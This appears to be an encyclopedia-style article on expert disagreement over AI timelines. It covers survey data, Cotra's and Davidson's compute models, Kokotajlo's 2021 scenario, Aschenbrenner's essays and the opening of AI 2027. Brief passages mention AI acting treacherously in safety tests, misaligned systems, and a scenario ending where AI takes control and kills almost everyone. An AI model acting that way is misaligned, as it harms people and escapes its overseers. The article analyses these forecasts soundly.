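# Expert disagreement over when transformative AI will arrive, and the use of scenario forecasts to influence the pace of development

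## What timeline estimates and scenario forecasts are

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability or have a specified effect on the world. Forecasters disagree by decades, and some have moved their own estimates by years within a few months. Most give their estimates as probabilities. A few have also written scenarios, which are dated stories of how the coming years might go, and since 2025 these have become a way to argue that companies and governments should slow AI development. The two best known come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes AI overtaking its own developers within about three years. In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay that point.

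### The events that people date

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" by its consequences, as AI of any kind that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers tend to miss how high this bar is. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The everyday sense of "transformative" probably adds to the confusion. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) pointed out that consulting firms were already discussing how AI "transforms" business, an effect far smaller than an industrial revolution.

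The other common terms describe what an AI can do. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines "much better" as exceeding the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

The group marks three earlier milestones on the way there, and several of its critics now argue in the same terms. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the first, the Automated Coder (AC), as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the second, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. These two definitions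 are practical because one can ask the people who run a company which they would choose. The third, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is defined by performance instead. It is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so could do all white-collar work.

"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, has no agreed meaning. The AI Futures Project uses it to mean TED-AI, while others use it for something weaker. Forecasts can depend heavily on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the group cites, the median estimate for its arrival was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

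Two people can expect the same events and still name different years for the arrival of AI. Suppose two analysts expect the same future. In 2028, an AI company can do without its human researchers. In 2029, AI outdoes experts at all desk work, and by 2030 human decisions can no longer change where things are heading. Power stations, factories and laws then take most of a decade to catch up, so the economy doesn't show a jump on the scale of the Industrial Revolution until 2038. Asked when "AI arrives", one analyst may say 2028 and the other 2038 because they count different events as its arrival.

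*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six different events that people date when they give timelines, including a particular capability, an impact on the physical world, a point of no return and a visible takeover by AI. One forecaster's record can also mix these events. In November 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote both scenarios, gave a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. Three years later, he gave 2027 as his median for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) joins both answers into one line on a chart of his past AGI forecasts.

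The gap between a capability and its economic effect matters most in public arguments. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, but holds that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Someone with that view can accept an early date for SAR and a late one for transformative AI. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly separates the claims that AI will soon take over and accelerate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will very shortly afterwards remake the world. A person can accept the earlier claims without accepting the later ones.

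### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

Even when the event is clearly defined, a single year such as "2032" usually summarizes a whole probability distribution. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032, and a 90% chance by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart and the last two are more than fifty years apart, a shape statisticians call right-skewed. This shape is natural for this subject because an event that hasn't happened yet can't arrive before the present, but obstacles could delay it for generations.

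In a skewed distribution the usual ways of naming a "typical" year come apart. Take an invented forecaster at the end of 2026 who, to keep the sums short, thinks only six years possible:

| Year of arrival | Chance of that year | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2030 | 15% | 55% |
| 2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2045 | 15% | 90% |
| 2070 | 10% | 100% |

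The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027. The median, the first year by which the chance reaches one half, is 2030. The mean, which weights each year by its probability, is about 2036, because 2070 raises the average considerably even with a tenth of the probability. All three correctly summarise the same opinion, but if a headline gives only "2027", few readers will guess that the forecaster gives that year a one-in-four chance.

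The mode is also jumpy. Let the forecaster have a slightly discouraging month and move three percentage points from 2027 to 2035. The most likely year leaps from 2027 to 2035. The median doesn't move, and the mean shifts by about three months. (The mean has its own trouble: a forecaster who puts any weight at all on "never" can't compute one. Medians are the usual currency partly for this reason.)

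Something similar happened to *AI 2027*. The year in the title was its authors' modal year when they published, and their medians were later. Around the turn of 2026, the Guardian, the Independent and other papers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his forecast back. As the AI Futures Project complained, the papers had compared the old mode with a date from the group's new model, run with Lifland's middle value for every input. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. The papers were therefore right that his forecast had moved later, and the shift was large for nine months. The group also admitted that it had not displayed its old medians, or its new mode, very prominently.

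### "Assuming no deliberate slowdown"

Many forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues give their dates "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, set a similar condition in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). On the current trajectory, he saw a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

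An event can be likely under a forecast's condition but unlikely overall. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. A reader who overlooks the condition would mistake the 60% for the forecaster's overall probability.

Conditional forecasts make sense because forecasters who want governments or companies to act have to describe what happens if nobody does, much as a doctor describes the course of an untreated illness. Mowshowitz says his timelines get longer if laboratories or governments pause development or agree on pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without necessarily stopping. But conditional forecasts are harder to score. If companies hold back somewhat in 2027 and no SAR appears,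 the forecaster can say that the condition wasn't met, while a critic can say that the forecast was wrong. The result then depends heavily on how much holding back counts as "substantial", which is better settled beforehand.

### Prediction, exploration and recommendation

Scenarios also contain dates and concrete events, and a reader who opens one in the middle may not be able to tell which of three quite different claims its authors are making.

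A scenario forecast is offered as a prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their goal in *AI 2027* is "predictive accuracy" and that the story is not a recommendation. They chose to be concrete and quantitative so that people could check years later who had been right, accepting that this meant depicting one of many possible futures. It is fair to judge such a forecast by comparing it with what happens.

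Exploratory scenarios make no such claim. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, built by combining six uncertainties, such as how fast capabilities grow and how far nations cooperate. They range from a "Slow Burn", in which progress slows, to a "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems (ones that don't act as intended) pose severe risks. The report leaves out any UK policy response so that officials can test policies against each future, and it doesn't estimate how likely the futures are. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four scenarios, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress.

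A scenario's place in such a set has little to do with its probability. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations, and discarded those its team judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One discarded combination had powerful AI models freely available for download and no large-scale misuse of them. The team did not think this unlikely, but it preferred the futures with misuse because they gave policymakers more to decide. That is a sensible way to design an exercise, but it means that the share of scenarios containing a disaster is not evidence of how likely a disaster is. Forecasters who want to make a claim about likelihood can attach numbers. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the age of AI* gives a plateau 5%, a continued pace 50% and an accelerated pace 45% over the following 36 months, so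 its calibration can be tested, unlike that of the British officials' scenarios.

*AI 2040* is a recommendation scenario. It shows what its authors think should happen, so the year in its title is not an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. In the post that announced it, the AI Futures Project explained that in this story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted to delay it. The authors forecast what would happen if governments adopted the plan, but not that governments will adopt it. Critics can therefore question whether the plan is desirable or whether its predicted consequences are realistic. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, calls scenarios that forecast "predictive" and scenarios that recommend "prescriptive", and would like to see competing examples of both.

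### AI that speeds up AI research

Much of the disagreement about dates stems from one mechanism, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Researchers at AI companies improve their systems by thinking of a change, writing the code to try it, running the experiment on expensive chips, and using the result to decide what to try next. AI can take over parts of this work, which produces better AI sooner, and the better AI can take over more of it. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, uses "intelligence explosion" for the rapid rise in capability that might follow once AI systems design and build their successors. Others call this "recursive self-improvement". The takeoff is the period between AI that automates AI research and superintelligence, and experts also disagree about how long it would last.

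Two things slow the loop. Ideas get harder to find because researchers pick the easy ones first, so each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Experiments also need chips, so a million tireless programmers sharing the same computers would spend most of their time waiting. The AI Futures Project therefore puts great weight on what it calls research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them, because better taste gets more out of the chips a company already has. In its account, a very fast takeoff usually requires taste to improve quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

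People who differ modestly about the strength of the feedback loop can end up a generation apart on the date. If the first doubling of AI capability takes a year and each later doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before, ten doublings take under four years. If each later doubling instead takes a quarter more time than the one before, ten doublings take about 33 years.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel argues that AI research suits the strengths of current systems unusually well. Mathematicians often value a proof for the understanding it gives them, whereas an AI company can use any recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter. A system that persistently tries combinations of known ideas is therefore already useful to the company. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the feedback loop of AI improving AI research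 can go far on a fixed stock of chips and data. In his debate with Kokotajlo, published as Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave such a runaway a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

AI that is superb at AI research may still be mediocre at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty, if learning those skills takes data that nobody can collect inside a data centre. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, observes that people with long timelines usually dispute this link between SAR and TED-AI, and that evidence of faster AI research has no bearing on it. Kokotajlo replies that the need for so much data is itself a research problem, which automated researchers would solve fairly soon. He may be right, but his reply assumes that the loop is strong, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone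 who shares Erdil's doubts.

In November 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, and Patel expected it by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. Mowshowitz thought the chance of even a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 was somewhat below 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

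## Before 2025: surveys, compute-based models and the first AI scenarios

Most of those dates would have looked early a few years ago. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. Before *AI 2027*, people could estimate a date by surveying researchers or extrapolating trends in computing power. A few people wrote scenarios instead, and *AI 2027* began as the sequel to one of them.

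### Asking the researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey that produced both the 2047 and the 2116 dates for human-level AI. The researchers ran the survey, the largest of its kind, in autumn 2023. They invited people who had published in the past year at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 people, about 15%, took part. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. A headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

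The two dates come from two versions of the question. One group of 1,714 people estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answer was 2047. Another 774 people estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, and their combined answer was 2116. Both groups were told to judge feasibility and ignore adoption.

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet the date for occupations was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned the questions within the same pool, so a difference in optimism between the two groups is unlikely to explain the gap. They also found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, and they don't know the cause. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered four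 particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant and AI researcher) and tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought difficulties to mind. They may also have pictured more physical work, or thought about adoption despite the instructions.

The form of the question also had a large effect. Half the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. For machines that could do every task, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away. Most AI researchers probably don't have a settled date in mind and come up with one when asked.

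The shift since the previous survey drew more attention than the framing effects:

| Milestone | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The survey can't prove that those releases changed respondents' minds, but the team checked the wider choice of conferences and found that it didn't appear to explain the shift. The 50% date for every occupation moved further, by 48 years, but the wait measured from the date of each survey shrank by roughly a third in both cases, from 38 years to 24 for every task and from 142 years to 93 for every occupation.

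Even the newer answers were too late in at least one field. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 22 years, and that it could solve a famous open problem within 27 years. AI systems were solving famous open problems by 2026, 24 years earlier than forecast. That is a large error, even though a 50% forecast leaves plenty of room for an early arrival. Patel was referring to this surge of solutions when he compared mathematics with AI research.

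In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after human-level AI arrived. Asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% of researchers chose a faster one, 35% a slower one and 27% the current one. The survey therefore does not show that the profession as a whole wants to slow down. Support for safety research was much broader, with 70% wanting society to prioritise it more.

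### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive, and she tried to calculate the date. Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, guessed in his Astral Codex Ten essay *Biological Anchors* that the foundation held most of the money in AI safety, so her answer mattered for grants. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers not to share the key graphs on social media because the numbers were still in flux. The graphs spread anyway, and for several years the report was the usual starting point for arguments about timelines.

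The report treats compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI system, as the scarce resource, because training works by trial and error on a huge scale and each trial requires calculation. Cotra therefore asked what year a project could first afford enough compute to train a transformative model, a single system whose copies would together count as transformative AI.

Nobody knew how much compute that would take, but there was one working example of general intelligence, the human brain, and Cotra estimated how much computation had gone into "training" it. The answer depends on what counts as training, so she used six comparisons, called biological anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, set out their values in a guide to the report. The last column below is a running total of the weights.

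| Anchor | What training has to match | Operations (median) | Weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized model, with trials of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% | 20% |
| Genome | A model with brain-like processing power and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 30% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized model, with trials of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 60% |
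| Long horizon | A brain-sized model, with trials of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% | 80% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor was far too low. For comparison, training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations.

The three "horizon" rows carry most of the weight. A horizon is the time it takes to find out whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. If a model is learning to write and one sentence is enough to judge it by, each trial is cheap. If the only useful test is whether a year-long research project succeeds, each trial costs a year of the model's thinking. Roughly, then:

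training compute = operations per second of thinking × seconds of thinking per trial × number of trials

Cotra estimated the first term from the brain and the number of trials from experience with existing systems. The number of trials rises with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. A trial could last anywhere from a second to thirty years, and Cotra named this length as her largest source of uncertainty.

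She then estimated how much compute a project could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest national economy. These assumptions give the amount of compute a project could afford each year, and the probability for that year is the share of the weight that lies below that amount. If each anchor were a single number, a project able to afford 10³⁶ operations would exceed the anchor in every row down to the medium horizon, for a probability of 60%. Cotra gave each anchor a wide spread, so the actual probability curve rises smoothly.

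The probability in Cotra's model reached 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model probably overestimated the probability for the following few years, because it left out some obstacles, and underestimated it for the distant future, when researchers would have found other routes.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040. The reason she ranked highest was a change in her view of what AI had to be able to do. She had been imagining a model that could handle almost any job a person can do remotely, but she came to think that automating AI research would be enough, since the automated researchers would then produce the rest. A good deal of the revision therefore came from this lower requirement, and only part of it from new evidence about how fast AI was progressing.

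### What Davidson added

In Cotra's calculation, AI contributes nothing to its own development until the transformative model is finished. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept her estimates of the compute required but dropped this assumption. In his model, AI systems that can do some of the work speed up research on software and chips. They also make the economy grow, which pays for larger training runs.

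To combine these gains, he used effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms let one operation do the work that ten did in 2020, effective compute grows tenfold even if physical compute stays the same. He then asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this would take 10,000 times more effective compute, though he found anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible.

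Davidson's estimate of the time needed to cross the gap changed a lot as he added detail to the model. With human investment alone, and effective compute growing about threefold a year, the crossing took eight years. Modeling human investment more fully, with more of the bottlenecks, raised that to twelve years, and including AI's help with the research cut it to five. Davidson then ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he thought plausible, and the median fell to about three years. The crossing took less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than twelve years in another tenth.

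His median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than the date he quoted for Cotra's model. Help from AI explains only part of the difference, because he also allowed for more spending and for getting more out of each system by running it on many chips.

In a talk at the AI company Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson used a small example to show why the loop need not stop as ideas get harder to find. Suppose one AI researcher takes three months to write three papers, and those papers let the company run two such researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling needs four papers, the pair finish in two months and progress speeds up. If it needs eight, they take four months and progress slows down. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the one before. His evidence, from image recognition, suggested that each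 doubling takes slightly less than twice the effort, but the data were very noisy and image recognition may be a poor guide to AI research in general.

The objection Davidson took most seriously was that experiments take time to run. He thought AI might shorten the wait by catching bugs before a run or stopping hopeless experiments early. He wanted AI companies to watch for signs that AI was speeding up its own development, and to have outside oversight and tighter security in place by the time those signs appeared, but he did not ask his audience to stop AI development.

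### How the models fared

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares both models with actual outcomes. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of compute, which is impressive because the data centre construction that followed would have sounded wild in 2020. But they badly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI measured it roughly tripling each year. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they had expected.

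The gap between 3.6 and 10.7 may not sound like decades, but it compounds. Suppose the required compute is a trillion times what GPT-3 used, which is roughly where the middle of Cotra's distribution lies. At a steady 3.6-fold a year, a trillionfold increase takes about 22 years. At 10.7-fold it takes under 12. (Her median was later than this suggests because she expected growth to slow.)

Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. She then adjusted the estimate downwards, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on the broad abilities a transformative model would need. Later work found faster progress on hard problems than on easy ones, where people have already made the obvious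 improvements. The study's rate was therefore too low for her purpose, and her adjustment lowered it further. She acknowledged the weakness in her report, writing that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's measured figures into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a success for the method, since correcting one or two inputs would have produced a startling and useful forecast in 2020. That seems too generous, because although 2030 agrees with what many forecasters believed in 2026, they could all be wrong. Only events can show whether the model's structure is sound.

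Many critics had focused on a different weakness, the anchors themselves. The highest requires ten trillion times as much compute as the lowest, and biology provides no basis for choosing between them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, distrusted the whole approach and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model rested mostly on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. A sympathetic reader who replaced the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet with ones he preferred got a median of around 2030. If the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, the forecast depends mostly on who chooses the inputs.

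Holden Karnofsky responded by claiming less for the method. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on his blog Cold Takes, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the model useful. In an earlier summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, he had called the evolution anchor very conservative, because machine learning improves far faster than natural selection does, and he expected some of the report's more extreme milestones to be reachable this century. Someone who thinks transformative AI is centuries away therefore has to explain why even an enormous amount of compute won't be enough. Karnofsky acknowledged one possible explanation, which is that it may be prohibitively hard to set up the trial and error for a task like doing original science. A bound of this kind was enough to justify spending money on the problem in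 2021, but a government could not use it to decide which year to prepare for.

Astral Codex Ten also replies that the anchors hardly mattered, because the extreme ones cancel out and a model that keeps only a brain-sized system with trials lasting hours or days gives almost the same dates. This shows that the average is stable, but not that it is correct. If the true requirement is 10,000 times lower than Cotra's middle value, the date moves about seven years earlier at her growth rate and about four years earlier at the measured one. The critics were right that the anchors left the date uncertain, but they mostly overlooked the growth rate, which caused more of the error. Nostalgebraist had mentioned it in passing.

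An admiring review posted under the *Draft report on AI timelines* counted the framework's looseness as a strength. The reviewer compared the framework to a climate model and pointed out that people who think data is scarcer than compute can enter their own numbers. This makes it useful for finding where two people disagree, though not for determining who is right.

Probably the most useful criticism came from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. He said Cotra should have used a range for each of several rates of progress instead of a single value. This made the model's forecasts seem more certain than they were, and the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

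### Stories with dates

Scenarios had a long history outside AI. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, used them to think through how a nuclear war might start, spread and end. Describing each event in turn made planners consider steps they could skip when they discussed "deterrence" in general. The oil company Shell took up the method, and by the early 1970s Pierre Wack and his fellow planners were writing several contrasting futures for the oil market. In one of them, the producing countries restricted supply and prices soared. When this happened in late 1973, Shell's managers had already thought about how to respond. Wack gave managers more than one future because he cared less about picking the right one than about getting them to question their assumptions.

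*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) presents a single scenario. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could, took it as given when writing 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He wanted to avoid starting from an ending and arranging events to reach it, as most stories do. He used Cotra's forecasts of falling training costs but assumed a somewhat faster decline. He expected the world to diverge from his story quickly, and wrote that anyone who held this against him should produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had done better.

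The story came out in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it, companies sell chatbots that are fun but unreliable, and by 2023 the excitement is "insane". By 2025 the companies have lost interest in making models bigger and prefer to let them run for longer, writing notes to themselves and working in teams that Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies". Safety researchers set traps to see whether the AIs will act treacherously, but disagree about what the results mean. In 2026, AI assistants become useful for serious work, chips are scarce again, and economic growth is no faster than before.

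Much of this happened, some of it in the year he gave. Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The notes and bureaucracies he described are recognisable as the step-by-step reasoning and teams of agents that AI companies now sell. Kokotajlo said he had reasoned from what the technology could already do to the obvious next step, and had been rather lucky with the exact years. He had underestimated how many people would use chatbots.

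He made mistakes about the technology too. In the story, AI agents grow out of systems that learn to play games, especially Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. An AI did play Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than in the story, but companies trained their agents on programming, mathematics and web research. He predicted that in 2024 companies would not build bigger models and the chip shortage would ease. Companies did build bigger models, and the shortage didn't ease, partly because new factories take longer to build than he had assumed. He also placed the chip battle in 2024, but the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022.

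Kokotajlo's largest error was about society. *What 2026 looks like* describes AI propaganda at length and predicts that by 2026 it will have helped to split the internet into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically missed on this. In 2021, technology companies had seemed to lean left and to moderate speech accordingly, and he assumed that the trend would continue, but the companies changed course. He also suggested that the propaganda might be as widespread as he had predicted without anyone noticing. That is possible, but explaining a miss this way makes it hard for a forecaster to recognise when he is wrong.

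Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summed up Kokotajlo's record in April 2025 with "He got it all right", and then listed exceptions. Neither this assessment nor the later scoring was independent, because Alexander had been volunteering on the new scenario for months and Kokotajlo did the later scoring himself, in an interview. The original story also gave no probabilities for its events, so it is hard to say how surprising each success was. Even so, a reader who took it seriously in 2021 would have been better prepared for the next five years of AI than almost anyone who relied on the surveys. The story was more accurate about what AI companies would build than about what people would do with it, which matters when judging scenarios whose endings depend on presidents and armies.

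Daniel Kokotajlo planned to continue *What 2026 looks like* past 2026. OpenAI hired him a year after its publication, and the job limited what he could say in public. He left in 2024, in a dispute that newspapers reported, and founded the AI Futures Project to write the rest of the scenario.

### "Situational Awareness" and the case for speed

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", about 165 pages of essays that are partly a forecast and partly a call to action. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

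Aschenbrenner extended trend lines. Compute for the largest training runs was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding about as much again, so effective compute was growing roughly tenfold a year. This is close to the rate Epoch AI measured and nearly three times the rate in Cotra's model. To translate compute into ability, he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, which came four years later, to a clever high-school student. He expected a jump of the same size over the next four years. He also expected companies to turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues by giving them tools, memory and time to think. Hundreds of millions of automated researchers might then fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year, a speed-up that Davidson had called a real possibility.

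The growth rates were good estimates. The comparison with schoolchildren was much weaker, since GPT-4 knew more law than any teenager and made mistakes that few teenagers would make. The comparison also gave no reason to think that the next step was an AI researcher. Cotra had at least tried to estimate, with her anchors, how much compute would be enough. Aschenbrenner replaced them with an impression of how clever the models seemed, which was simpler and easier to argue with but no better supported.

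His recommendations followed from the date and from his belief that whoever reached superintelligence first would have a decisive military advantage. He argued that the United States should quickly build the power stations and data centres at home, and that AI companies should guard their models as military secrets because China could otherwise steal them. He thought the government should take charge of the work, in something like the wartime Manhattan Project, and expected it to do so by 2027 or 2028. He also took the danger of losing control of AI seriously, and argued that a country with a comfortable lead could spend some months of it on safety, which would not be possible in a close race.

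In November 2024, five months after the essays appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China made a Manhattan Project for AI its leading recommendation. It is hard to say how much the essays influenced the recommendation.

If Chinese officials believe the same forecast, the argument gives them the same reason to hurry. The lead that was supposed to leave time for caution then shrinks. *AI 2027* appeared ten months after "Situational Awareness" and has much the same plot, with automated researchers, Chinese theft of the leading American model and closer ties between the government and the AI companies. But in Astral Codex Ten's description of the story, the race leads both countries to cut corners on safety.

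## April 2025: the AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* as a website on 3 April 2025. Its story begins in mid-2025, goes month by month through 2027 and then splits into two endings. AI kills almost everyone in 2030 in one ending, and people keep control of it in the other. Five supplements explain the reasoning about computing power, security, timelines, takeoff and the goals AI systems might develop.

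### How five people wrote it

Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme, wrote most of the first draft in early 2024. Kokotajlo had the overall vision and gave some help with the draft. Thomas Larsen, who had founded an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, joined around mid-2024. Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, worked part-time on the chip and security forecasts. Scott Alexander volunteered to make the text more engaging. He spent far less time on it than the others, but Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, that Alexander had probably done a great deal for its success.

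The team wrote the scenario forwards, one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had done in 2021. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started over, and they did this many times before they had a version they found plausible.

Working forward like this can leave out extraordinary events. If there is a 3% chance of one each month, a writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over three years is about two in three. Lifland said the team had tried to correct for this but probably hadn't gone far enough.

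The supplements shaped the story less than a reader might assume. Dean's compute forecast came early, and the authors used it more or less directly. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the plot by a year would have required extensive rewriting. They influenced the spacing of some milestones but mostly explain what the authors already believed.

The draft also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. In each, 8 to 14 people spend four hours acting out the arrival of advanced AI, starting from April 2027 in the scenario, when an American company has automated coding and China has stolen a copy of its AI. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, most sessions end with superintelligence, all involve cyberattacks, and a few escalate to a world war. The exercises probably helped the authors find moves they had missed, but they aren't evidence that automated coding or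 the theft will happen, because the players begin with both. The group starts the exercises in April 2027, before the scenario's best-known events, because that is the last point in the story that feels to the group anything like a robust prediction.

More than 100 people commented on drafts, including Yoshua Bengio, the most-cited computer scientist, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI methods. The group offered $100 for any error, at least $250 for an argument that would have changed the story substantially, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

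### The story up to October 2027

AI 2027 uses fictional companies to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain leads its American competitors by three to nine months, and DeepCent is its Chinese rival.

In mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents that can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet. These agents fail often enough to be mocked online, while more specialised ones quietly begin to change programming and research. OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world. It makes its next model, Agent-1, especially good at AI research, because a company that automates its own research can outpace its competitors.

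By early 2026, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The authors call this a research progress multiplier of 1.5. Kokotajlo and colleagues give a new value at each stage:

| Date | Model | Multiplier | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Solves well-specified coding problems quickly, but fails at simple long tasks |
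| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Almost matches top experts at building and running experiments |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Does all the coding |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Does most of the research, though the best human researchers still help |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | Dominates AI research |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Outdoes any human at AI research, even as a single copy |

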